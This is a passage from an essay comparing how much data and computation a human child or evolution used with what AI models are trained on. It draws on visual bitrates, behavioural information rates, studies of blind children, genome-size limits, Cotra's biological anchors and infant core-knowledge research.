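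LeCun's older number is closer to the maximum the optic nerves could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate at most 100 million bits per second for each nerve, assuming very strong stimulation makes every fibre fire 50 times a second. That would be about 25 megabytes per second for both eyes.

Part of the increase in corpus size also comes from a change in units. If LeCun assumed the same reading speed both times, the rise from 170,000 to 400,000 years of reading implies about 2.4 times as much text. The rest of the fivefold increase would come from counting about four bytes per token, roughly one per letter, instead of two. This choice about how to store text substantially changed a comparison that many people repeat as a fact about children.

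The total also depends on where in the visual system the data is counted. Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye, which come before the optic nerve, can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. At that rate, two eyes would deliver about 2 × 10^16 bytes over four years, 200 times the text corpus. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* uses a similar approach for all the senses and reaches about 159 petabytes (1.6 × 10^17 bytes) by age 30, including 153 petabytes from vision.

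The total is much smaller if the data is counted deeper in the visual system. *The restless brain* estimates that visual information arrives at the retina at about 10^10 bits per second, leaves the eye through the optic nerve at 10^6, and reaches the input layer of the visual cortex at 10^4. At that last rate, a four-year-old's visual cortex has received about 7 × 10^10 bytes, or 70 gigabytes, which is less than a thousandth of the text corpus. These figures are rough, and the one for the optic nerve is well below what Koch and colleagues' measurements imply. But counting at the cortex instead of at the retina's light-sensitive cells reduces the total by a factor of about 300,000, and it is not obvious which point corresponds to a model's training data.

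*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 essay, calculates that a three-year-old would have had to take in about 474,000 bits per waking second to match the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 65B. The essay says the senses easily supply this. The optic nerves carry about 40 times that rate, but on the figures above, the rate at the visual cortex is almost 50 times too low.

The most careful recalculation, in an appendix to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, covers a child's life to age 12. It uses the guinea pig measurements, adds only 20% for the second eye because the two eyes see much the same scene, and arrives at about 300 terabytes (3 × 10^14 bytes). That is about four times the size of a 40-trillion-token corpus, which takes up about 80 terabytes. The ratio rises to about 15 if one counts only the text's information content, because text is predictable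 enough to compress to a quarter of its size. This correction is a little one-sided. The retina does compress its input, but the paper acknowledges that visual experience still has plenty of redundancy over longer periods, and the calculation doesn't remove it.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, instead count how much information people use when they do things. They measure it in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To find the rate for an activity, they ask how many different things the person could have done in the time, ignoring variations that make no difference. For typing, they count which keys the person presses but not how hard, because pressing harder doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this rate as the uncertainty about an outcome that a person removes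 each second.

An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar results, which suggests that the fingers are not what limits typing speed. A champion card memoriser needed 12.74 seconds to learn the order of a shuffled pack, which has about 2^226 possible orders, for a rate of 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister take 10 bits per second as a typical value, and most of the other activities in their survey fall between 5 and 50.

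People use about 10 bits of information per second, roughly one part in 100 million of what reaches their senses. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at that rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

The three ways of counting give very different results for a four-year-old. The words row in the table is calculated from Frank's upper bound for 48 months, at about four bytes a word because people use short words with small children.

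| What one counts | Rate | Bytes by age four | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard | 10^6 words a month | 2 × 10^8 | 500,000 times less |
| Signals in the optic nerves | 2 megabytes per second | 10^14 | About equal |
| Information used in behaviour | 10 bits per second | 7 × 10^7 | 1.4 million times less |

The last row overstates the shortfall because Zheng and Meister's rate counts one bit of information for a predictable letter, while the corpus size counts the eight bits used to store each letter. At one bit per letter, the corpus shrinks to about 1.2 × 10^13 bytes, which is about 170,000 times the child's total. The words row doesn't change, because the same conversion applies to both sides.

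The figures for words and behaviour are also closer to each other than the table suggests. At one bit per letter, the speech a talkative household provides in four years comes to about a third of what a child could use in that time at 10 bits per second. Only the optic nerve figure differs from the others by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). This seriously limits the estimate's use for childhood, because children spend much of their early years learning to walk, keep their balance and catch a ball, and few of the tasks in the survey resemble these.

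### Which count predicts learning

A useful measure of data should track how much a learner can learn from it. Token count does this fairly well for language models, which generally improve as developers add more text of similar quality. Nobody has shown a similar relationship between the number of bytes that enter a child's eyes and how much the child learns.

LeCun has a good argument for the importance of sensory experience that doesn't depend on the byte count. In a published conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that six-month-old babies mostly don't expect every unsupported object to fall, but by ten months they do. In between, they drop one toy after another from their high chairs to watch what happens. A helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned. On Fridman's podcast, he added that nothing animals learn has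 anything to do with language. A cat that understands almost no words can still judge a jump, so a word count is the wrong measure for that kind of skill.

LeCun hoped for years that a network could learn such things by predicting what happens next in a video, but this proved much harder than predicting text. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no model can do that for every possible next frame, and a model that tries to predict each pixel does badly. LeCun proposes having the network learn a summary of the scene that leaves out whatever it can't predict, and make its predictions about that summary. He compares this to the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature without using the position of each molecule.

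If LeCun is right that a learner must discard most of a scene before it can learn from it, then it isn't learning from all 10^14 bytes, and the byte count is much less meaningful. The argument supports the view that video is useful for learning things that are hard to learn from text, but it gives no reason to think a byte of video is as useful as a byte of text.

Some people defend the byte count against the objection that sensory data is redundant. Le's notes include LeCun's remark that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. This has some merit, since a network can only learn to predict one part of a scene from another if the parts are related. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* adds that text is redundant too, because people write about politics, food and sport every day.

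But video is far more redundant than text. An uncompressed high-definition film runs at over a billion bits per second, and streaming services send a version that looks nearly the same at about 5 million. A toddler who watches the same cartoon a hundred times receives a hundred times as many bytes as one who watches it once, but surely doesn't learn a hundred times as much. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this objection in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calling the raw sensory bitrate meaningless. He says that attempts to measure the content of images usually find that an image is equivalent to a few hundred or a thousand tokens.

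This allows a rough count of vision in tokens. If a child took in one fresh image every waking second, at 500 tokens each, the total by age four would be about 3 × 10^10 tokens, roughly a thousandth of a 40-trillion-token corpus. This is consistent with Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses by adulthood. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* claims that the non-verbal stream contains at least as many tokens as the largest corpora, but its supporting appendix counts bits leaving the retina and never converts them into tokens. Including vision probably narrows the gap between a child's data and a model's by a few orders of magnitude but still leaves a large one.

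People also keep very little of what they see. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room, which shows how little they took in beyond what held their attention. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's 10^14 synapses could store at most about 50 terabytes. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old's optic nerves have already delivered about twice that, so the child can't have stored it all.

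Some sensory data could still shape the brain without the child being able to recall it. Zheng and Meister address this possibility with an old experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that they saw only edges within about 20 degrees of vertical. The kittens' visual cortex reorganised to some extent. Narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only about two bits of information, so that is all the kittens acquired even if they learned the new range perfectly.

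The calculation correctly measures how much information the finished lesson contains, but forecasters are asking a different question. AI developers want to know, in large part, how many examples a learner needs, and a learner may need thousands to acquire two bits. The kitten case also involves a very simple property of images. Learning to recognise a few hundred faces or to judge whether a stack of blocks will topple must involve more than two bits, though Zheng and Meister would probably reply that it is still far less than 10^14 bytes.

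### People who never had the visual stream

The strongest evidence against measuring childhood in sensory bytes comes from people born blind. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, raised it in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He thinks more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, although he notes that how to calculate this is controversial. People born blind receive none of that visual data, yet they are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that require sight. If learning depended on bytes the way a language model's learning depends on tokens, losing 99% of them should be catastrophic.

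Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how blind children learn to talk in *Language and Experience* (1985). The children tended to start a little late and then caught up. One girl, Kelli, had worked out a sensible meaning for "look" without any visual experience, using it for exploring with her hands. When the researchers told her to look up, she reached upwards, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. When they told her she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped or stroked it, and when they let her look, she felt it all over.

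Later studies found the same ability in adults and examined it in more detail. Marina Bedny and colleagues, in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), asked people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Participants blind from birth distinguished "peek" from "stare" and "flash" from "glow" much as sighted people did. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny found in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019) that blind and sighted adults largely agreed about the size, shape and texture of animals but disagreed about colour.

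This is consistent with LeCun's view that people learn about the world by acting in it. A blind child still picks things up, drops them, climbs on the furniture and hears what happens, and learns about gravity that way. But the evidence shows that this learning needs far less than 10^14 bytes, because touch, hearing and movement supply a small fraction of the sensory total and seem to be enough.

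People who are both deaf and blind would provide an even stronger test, but the results would be harder to interpret. Helen Keller, whom Turing used as his example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, so she had already seen and heard for more than a year. Children born deafblind are rare, and the conditions that cause deafblindness often affect the brain in other ways.

LeCun's calculation compares a child's visual input with text alone. Byrnes also points out that many of today's leading AI models train on images and video, which should be counted if the child's visual input is. He expects that this would add a lot of bytes on the AI side.

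Patel extends the argument to deaf people who communicate by signing and reading, who he says are fully intelligent despite taking in far less than 200 million words' worth of language. He gives no measurements, and the claim is doubtful for children whose parents sign fluently, since they may see about as much language as hearing children hear. Deaf children whose parents don't sign are a better test of the effects of scarce language. In *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (2002), Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi found that deaf adults who had little access to any language in early childhood did much worse in a language they learned later than those who had acquired one early, whether signed or spoken. The adults with little early language had seen as much as anyone else. By the count in the table, the language they missed would have come to at most about 200 megabytes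 by age four.

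## What evolution contributed before birth

Counts of the computation and data in a human lifetime start at birth. By then, natural selection has shaped the brain's layout, its rules for learning and the few things a newborn can do before it has learned anything. A lifetime anchor leaves out the computation and data that process used. *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) suggests that training a network from random parameters may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept.

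Evolution's contribution can be measured by how much information it left in the genome or by how much computation it took to find that information. These can be very different. The combination of a safe with 20 dials of ten digits each fits on a scrap of paper, but a thief who tries combinations at random could need 10^20 attempts. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 200 attempts are enough, though the combination is just as long. The human genome is also short, but that doesn't show that evolution contributed little or that engineers could find an equivalent with little computation.

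### What the genome can hold

The human genome is a string of about 3 × 10^9 chemical letters. Each letter is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, and the whole string holds about 750 megabytes. Only part of this concerns the brain. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that people share a significant portion of their genome with plants, which have no nervous system.

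Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much information the genome would need to list every connection in the brain. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 connections takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if every letter described the brain. *Lost in translation* makes the most generous assumption, one bit per connection, and still finds the genome more than 10,000 times too small.

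A genome could list every connection between neurons only in very small animals. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. In larger brains, Zador argues, the genome has to supply rules for wiring neurons. A short rule can describe a network of any size. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid, however many neurons there are. Real brains often seem to repeat the same small circuits many times, as one would expect if short rules built them.

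Zador describes two learning processes, one inside the other. Evolution adjusts the brain's wiring rules from generation to generation, and each animal then learns within its own lifetime. Evolution drew on the experience of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and a count of one child's experience includes none of it. Zador suggests that training networks on labelled examples could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning", because it has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning.

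The genome's small size may even be useful, because a short genome has no room for details that matter in only one situation. This may favour wiring rules that work in many situations. The human genome could have been much longer, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times longer than ours.

### What the search cost

Cotra's evolution anchor, the total for all animal nervous systems so far, is the product of three rough guesses:

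- Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, since around the time animals split from other complex life.
- About 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment.
- The average animal performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, which is her guess for a nematode.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" estimates that evolution used about 10^41 FLOP. This is the product of the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons evolved and the roughly 10^25 FLOP per second performed by all the animals alive at a given time. The report models the average animal as a nematode because nematodes are so numerous. Together, 10^21 nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, slightly more than the world's seven billion people did when Cotra wrote, and for almost all of evolutionary history there were no people.

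The evolution anchor is 10^17 times the lifetime compute anchor. Dividing that ratio by the 6 × 10^9 bits in the genome gives about 17 million human lifetimes of computation per bit. The division is crude, because the genome encodes livers and immune systems as well as the brain, but it shows that the genome's length is a poor guide to how much computation it took to find it.

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation earlier, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They estimated that the world's insects have about 10^24 neurons in total, raised this to 10^25 to allow for other animals, and noted that a very simple simulation uses about 1,000 FLOP per second per neuron. Over a billion years that comes to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, or 3,000 times Cotra's total. Much of the difference arises because Cotra assumes only about 30 FLOP per second per neuron for nematodes. Shulman and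 Bostrom's own range covers 13 orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail a simulation needs.

The genome anchor estimates the computation needed for a more efficient search than evolution's. It assumes that a transformative model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, but must learn from feedback that takes as long to arrive as it did in evolution. In Cotra's formula, the model runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and each stretch of experience lasts between one and 32 years, with a typical value of about five. Her median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP therefore implies about two billion stretches, or two to three for each parameter. The long-horizon neural network hypothesis makes similar assumptions about feedback but assumes about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which raises the median to 10^38 FLOP.

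Cotra doubted that researchers could build such a compact model within a few years. Each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per subjective second, while parameters in ordinary networks are used in one to 100 each time the network runs. To design it, researchers would have to understand how the genome builds a brain or invent something just as good. Even then, nobody knows whether gradient descent, the standard method of training a network through many small adjustments, could find the right parameter values.

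She also proposed a test. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so by the same reasoning a little over $2 million should have been enough in 2020 to train a roughly mouse-level model that could quickly learn new video games. Nobody had such a model, despite various attempts. Today's models learn new tasks far better, but the leading ones have many times more parameters than the genome has bytes, so their success doesn't support the genome anchor.

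She took another interpretation more seriously, in which a model might be as large as engineers like, and the genome's size indicates only how much of what the model learns requires feedback delayed by years. Most of the training could then use short tasks that take little compute.

### Why engineers might need less computation, or more

Natural selection was a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Cotra notes that habitats limit the size of animal populations, which were probably still far larger than an efficient search would have needed. Luck also has a large effect on which animals leave offspring, so each life is a noisy test of a brain's design. Shulman and Bostrom add that bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and that learning ability is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Much of the selection on Earth went into contests between parasites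 and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers could avoid all of this, which Shulman and Bostrom say might make the search 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude more efficient, though they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

By 2020, AI training was already more computationally efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than the world's animals perform in a second. Cotra points out that if AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. She estimated about a 10% chance that training a transformative model would take more computation than the evolution anchor, though she thought 25% was defensible.

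The strongest reason to think 10^41 FLOP is too low is that it covers only brains. Evolution tested those brains in the real world, but engineers would have to simulate a physically realistic one. If they used as much compute for the world as for the brains, each nematode would get 10,000 FLOP per second for its body and everything around it, which is very little. But if they divided the same compute by area, each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which a modest graphics card can supply.

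Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected other people's estimates of the compute needed to simulate the environment. These range from negligible to 10^60 FLOP, the latter for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence but gave up after about 15 hours. They also thought an estimate based on such a world would be speculative, whereas the evolution anchor is supposed to rest on what evolution actually took.

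Cotra also left out computation in cells that came before neurons, and she thought simulating the smallest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She kept her median at 10^41 instead of reducing it for evolution's inefficiency, partly to make up for omissions like these.

### Only successful planets have observers

The 10^41 figure also covers only the computation on a single planet where the search succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in every 10^1000 planets with life. Every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors, so our existence alone can't show whether Earth is typical or extremely lucky. If Earth is lucky, repeating the search reliably would also require the computation for the planets where it failed.

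How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the class of all observers. All observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, so having evolved is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, and one has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

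Impressive intelligence evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use. So did crows, which last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Observers would have to find that human-level intelligence evolved at least once, but they would not necessarily find clever octopuses. The existence of clever octopuses is therefore evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever brain is not extremely hard. It is weaker evidence about the last stretch to human ability, which no other living species has covered, or about the origin of nervous systems, which octopuses and crows inherited from the same ancestor.

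The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how many improbable steps it required. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with only the successes reported. Even a lock that would take a million years on average opens within a fraction of an hour in the successful cases. The time left at the end tends to be about as long as the gaps between the hard locks, so a long leftover suggests there were few of them. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared. From this, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight extremely improbable steps, and at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago.

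This rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but a few early steps could still have needed extraordinary luck. Ahuja and Schmidt report one estimate that allowing for the selection effect could raise the total by as much as six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested his idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They trained a large network to do a task and a much smaller "genomic" network to generate the large one's connections. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, which stood for the molecular tags on a real neuron's surface. Given the labels of two neurons, the genomic network produced the strength of the connection between them.

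The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the genomic network to reproduce its connections. They restarted the large network from this imperfect reproduction and repeated the cycle many times. Finally, they tested the large network using only the connections the genomic network had generated, with no further training.

| Task | Compression | Skill before further training | Skill after ordinary training |
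|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500-fold | Nearly the full score | Full score |

A network with random connections scores about 10% on the digits and the photographs, so the small genome preserved most of the skill. Compression sometimes improved what the network learned. With ordinary training, a simulated cheetah often found odd ways to move forward, such as sliding on its back, while cheetahs that started from a genomic network ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the cheetahs from the genomic network adapted much faster than the ordinary ones, which had to unlearn those odd movements.

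However, a lifetime anchor works only if evolution provided a brain that learns quickly, and the evidence for this was mixed. In the photograph task, the networks started ahead but improved at the same rate as networks that started from random connections. Passing on the first two layers of a photograph network sped up learning to read house numbers, but a genome that encoded digit recognition slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes.

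The digit experiment also shows that a short recipe can take a lot of training to find. The genomic network had only about 2,000 parameters, but the researchers needed 500 cycles to find it, each of which showed the large network 10,000 images. Those five million images are about four times as many as the large network needed to learn the task in the ordinary way. Evolution relies on mutation and selection, which are far less efficient than the gradient descent the researchers used throughout, and it cannot copy what an animal learned back into its genes.

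The compression in these experiments is still far below the factor of about 600,000 by which the brain's wiring exceeds the genome. Later work has extended the method without closing that gap. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that generates a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed strength. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small generating network produced networks that performed two tasks as well as directly trained ones and had much more compressible connections.

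### Old skills and new ones

Evolution contributed more to some human abilities than to others. Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the example of a robot playing chess against grandmasters, where choosing the moves is easier than moving the pieces.

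Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving evolved over a very long period, while abstract thought is recent. Erdil refines this. By 2024, leading AI systems used at least as much computation in training as a human brain does by age 30, and far more data. He reasoned that since people still did many things better, the brain must have better algorithms for them. Selection would have produced such algorithms only for skills that are old and made a large difference to how many descendants an animal left. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Mathematics and scientific research are too new, and there was probably little direct selection for them.

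Erdil suggests a rough way to tell which skills evolution refined. Selection reduces variation between people, so a skill that varies little has probably been under heavy selection. Almost everyone can walk across a cluttered room, but the best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones. He therefore expected AI to automate abstract reasoning and software engineering relatively early, and surgery, plumbing and car repair later. AI's progress in mathematics and software has been much as he expected.

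If he is right, no single number can correct the lifetime compute anchor for what evolution supplied. Cotra's factor of 1,000 might be far too large for proving theorems and far too small for repairing a car. Even her evolution anchor mixes skills that selection worked on for hundreds of millions of years with skills too new for it to have refined.

One objection comes from Moravec himself, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in a passage that Zador quotes. He says it works only because much older knowledge of how to see and move supports it. If so, mathematics also depends on most of what evolution supplied, and a machine would need a substitute for that knowledge before it could learn mathematics with as little training as a child needs. Zador concluded in 2019 that AI should first aim for a mouse's abilities, after which human intelligence might be a small step.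 AI systems have since become very good at language and mathematics without first learning to do what a mouse does. Either reasoning doesn't need this older knowledge, or a model can get enough of it from what people have written.

Differences in the amount of training data could also explain the evidence for Erdil's ordering, as he partly accepts. There is a huge amount of text and computer code to train on and far less data on how to fix a sink, so some skills may have come late to AI because examples are scarce, however long evolution spent on them. If data is the obstacle, robots should improve about as quickly as language models did once developers collect enough data on movement, whereas if the obstacle is evolution's head start, they should still need far more practice than a child does.

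## Innate expectations, bodies and other people in children's learning

Babies' behavior shows some of what evolution gave them. They seem to expect certain things of the world before they have had much chance to learn them, they soon choose what to look at and grab, and they pay special attention to other people. A count of the words or bytes that reach a child doesn't capture what the child does with them. These traits could help explain why a child learns to talk from far less language than a language model needs. It is hard to estimate how much each trait helps, because developmental psychologists usually study whether babies can do something and rarely how many examples that ability saves them.

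### What babies expect

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard University, argues that babies learn quickly because they start with core knowledge, mental systems that each deal with one kind of thing. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, described four such systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and thought there might be a fifth. An agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, such as a person or a hen. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six, including places and social partners. The systems work automatically, and people are hardly aware of them. Monkeys, rodents and birds seem to share some of them, so Spelke thinks they evolved long ago.

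Much of her evidence comes from how long babies look at things. Babies lose interest in a scene they have watched for a while and look longer when something about it changes. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke used this to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a single object. The babies watched a rod whose middle was behind a block until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. If the rod had been still, the babies looked at both for about equally long, so they apparently had no expectation about what was behind the block. If the two visible ends had moved from side to side together, the babies looked longer at the two short rods, as though they had taken the moving ends for parts of one object.

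Adults would assume the rod was whole in either case, so babies start out knowing much less than adults. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe, which came out one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, the babies were no more surprised to see one object than two, though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. They seem to keep track of objects by where they are and how they move, and to learn later that one kind of object doesn't turn into another.

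The other systems are about as crude. Newborns who hear 4 or 12 syllables look longer at a picture with the matching number of shapes, but they can't tell 4 from 8. Three-month-olds who have watched a hand reach over a barrier to touch an object expect the hand to reach straight for the object once the barrier is gone. Expectations this general can be stated briefly, which matters if they have to come from a genome too short to describe the brain's wiring.

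One of Spelke's examples shows how such an expectation could save data. Barbara Landau led a young blind child from her mother to each of three objects in a room and back. Landau then took the child to one object and asked her to go to another. The child turned in about the right direction and walked about the right distance, along a path she had never taken. In a house with 20 places to learn, a child who understands distance and direction could learn them all from 19 trips out from one starting point, while a child who had to learn each route separately would need 190 trips. The saving grows with the number of places, so no fixed multiplier describes it.

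### Innate, or learned very early

Landau's child was old enough to walk and talk, so she may have learned some geometry by moving around. Most studies of core knowledge have the same problem. A four-month-old has been awake for around 1,100 hours, and at LeCun's rate of 2 megabytes per second, the optic nerves have delivered about 8 terabytes in that time. Empiricists, who think that most knowledge comes from experience, can reasonably say that this is enough to learn that things that move together are usually joined.

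Tests of newborns have given mixed results. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the rod experiment with newborns in 1990, the babies looked longer at the complete rod, which suggests that they had seen two separate pieces. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found in 2006 that newborns did see a whole rod if it jumped rapidly between positions. Spelke takes this as a sign that the ability starts in the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old part of the brain that responds to such movement. An empiricist could reply that a newborn who succeeds only with jumping rods still has a lot to learn about ordinary ones.

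Experiments with animals are more convincing because researchers can control what an animal has seen. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson built a "visual cliff", a platform between a shallow step and a deep drop, with a sheet of glass over both so that no animal could fall. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first and began to avoid the deep side after a few days in the light. The cats can't have learned this from accidents, since they had walked on the deep side without falling.

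Newborns' interest in faces is the best-known case in people. Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu reported in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975) that babies a few minutes old turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. The preference is not very specific. Spelke notes that newborns are as interested in a monkey or sheep looking straight at them as in a person doing so. Chiara Turati and colleagues found in 2002 that newborns prefer patterns with more in the top half than the bottom, whether or not they look like faces.

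Even a preference this simple could help a baby a great deal, because it steers the baby towards the most useful examples to learn from. Researchers disagree about how much the learning then depends on experience. Yoichi Sugita raised monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces, and reported in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008) that they still preferred faces to other objects. Michael Arcaro and colleagues did a similar experiment and reported in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017) that their monkeys never developed the brain patches that normally specialise in faces, and looked more at hands.

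Early data may also be impossible to replace. Richard Le Grand and colleagues, in *Early visual experience and face processing* (2001), tested people who were born with cataracts and had surgery between two and six months of age. At least nine years later, they were still worse than other people at telling faces apart by the spacing of the eyes and mouth. The visual input they missed was a tiny fraction of what they had received since, so the value of a byte must depend on the age at which a child receives it.

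Experience also starts before birth. Newborns respond differently to different languages because they have heard speech in the womb. Spelke describes recordings from fetal mice in which cells in the retina fire in patterns like those produced when an animal sees its surroundings while moving forward, though the mice have not yet seen anything. If human brains do something similar, it would be misleading to call the result either innate or learned, because the genome would specify a way of generating practice data and the brain would train on it. A count of childhood data would miss this stage, but the stage would require no experience of the outside world.

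Newborns also learn so quickly that finding an ability soon after birth is only weak evidence that it is innate. In *Rapid learning of a phonemic discrimination in the first hours of life* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2022), newborns listened to ordinary vowels and to the same vowels played backwards, which they are unlikely to have heard in the womb. After about five hours, their brain responses to the two kinds of sound differed from those of babies who had not had this training.

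### What adults' expectations are worth in a video game

The clearest measurement of how much expectations help comes from adults. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small platform game in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink blob. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed the game's appearance or controls to remove things players could normally guess, without changing the underlying game. A different group of 120 people played each version.

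| What changed | Average time to finish | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | – |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 minutes | 1.7 times |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | About 3 minutes | 1.7 times |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 2 times |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 2.4 times |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 2.6 times |
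| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 3.4 times |
| Empty space has textures and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes | 4.2 times |
| Objects are plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 4.3 times |
| All the visual cues are missing at once | 20 minutes | 11 times |

Some rows include the changes made in others. The version with decoys also replaces the objects with plain blocks, so the decoys account only for the increase from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most general expectations are the most valuable. Expecting that separate-looking things are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike helps more than knowing that keys open doors.

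The elevenfold slowdown is probably an underestimate, because the researchers stopped play after 30 minutes and many people gave up before finishing. It could also overstate how much the expectations help, because a player who sees platforms where there is only empty space is worse off than one with no expectations, and the version with misleading pictures was harder than the version with none. The experiment measures the difference between having good expectations and having useless or wrong ones, and a newborn is in neither position.

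To check that the altered games weren't simply harder to see, the researchers gave simplified versions to a learning program that started with no knowledge of games. It did about equally well whether or not the objects were recognisable. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption that they do.

People also played the simplified game. They needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, or 6,500 with unrecognisable pictures, while the program needed about 4 million either way. People were therefore about 1,300 times more efficient than the program with normal graphics and about 600 times more efficient with unrecognisable ones, so recognisable pictures account for only a factor of two. Even if they accounted for a factor of 11, as in the larger game, people would still be more than 100 times more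 efficient. People playing with unrecognisable pictures still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The program was also a fairly weak learner by today's standards, so part of the remaining gap comes from learning methods rather than expectations.

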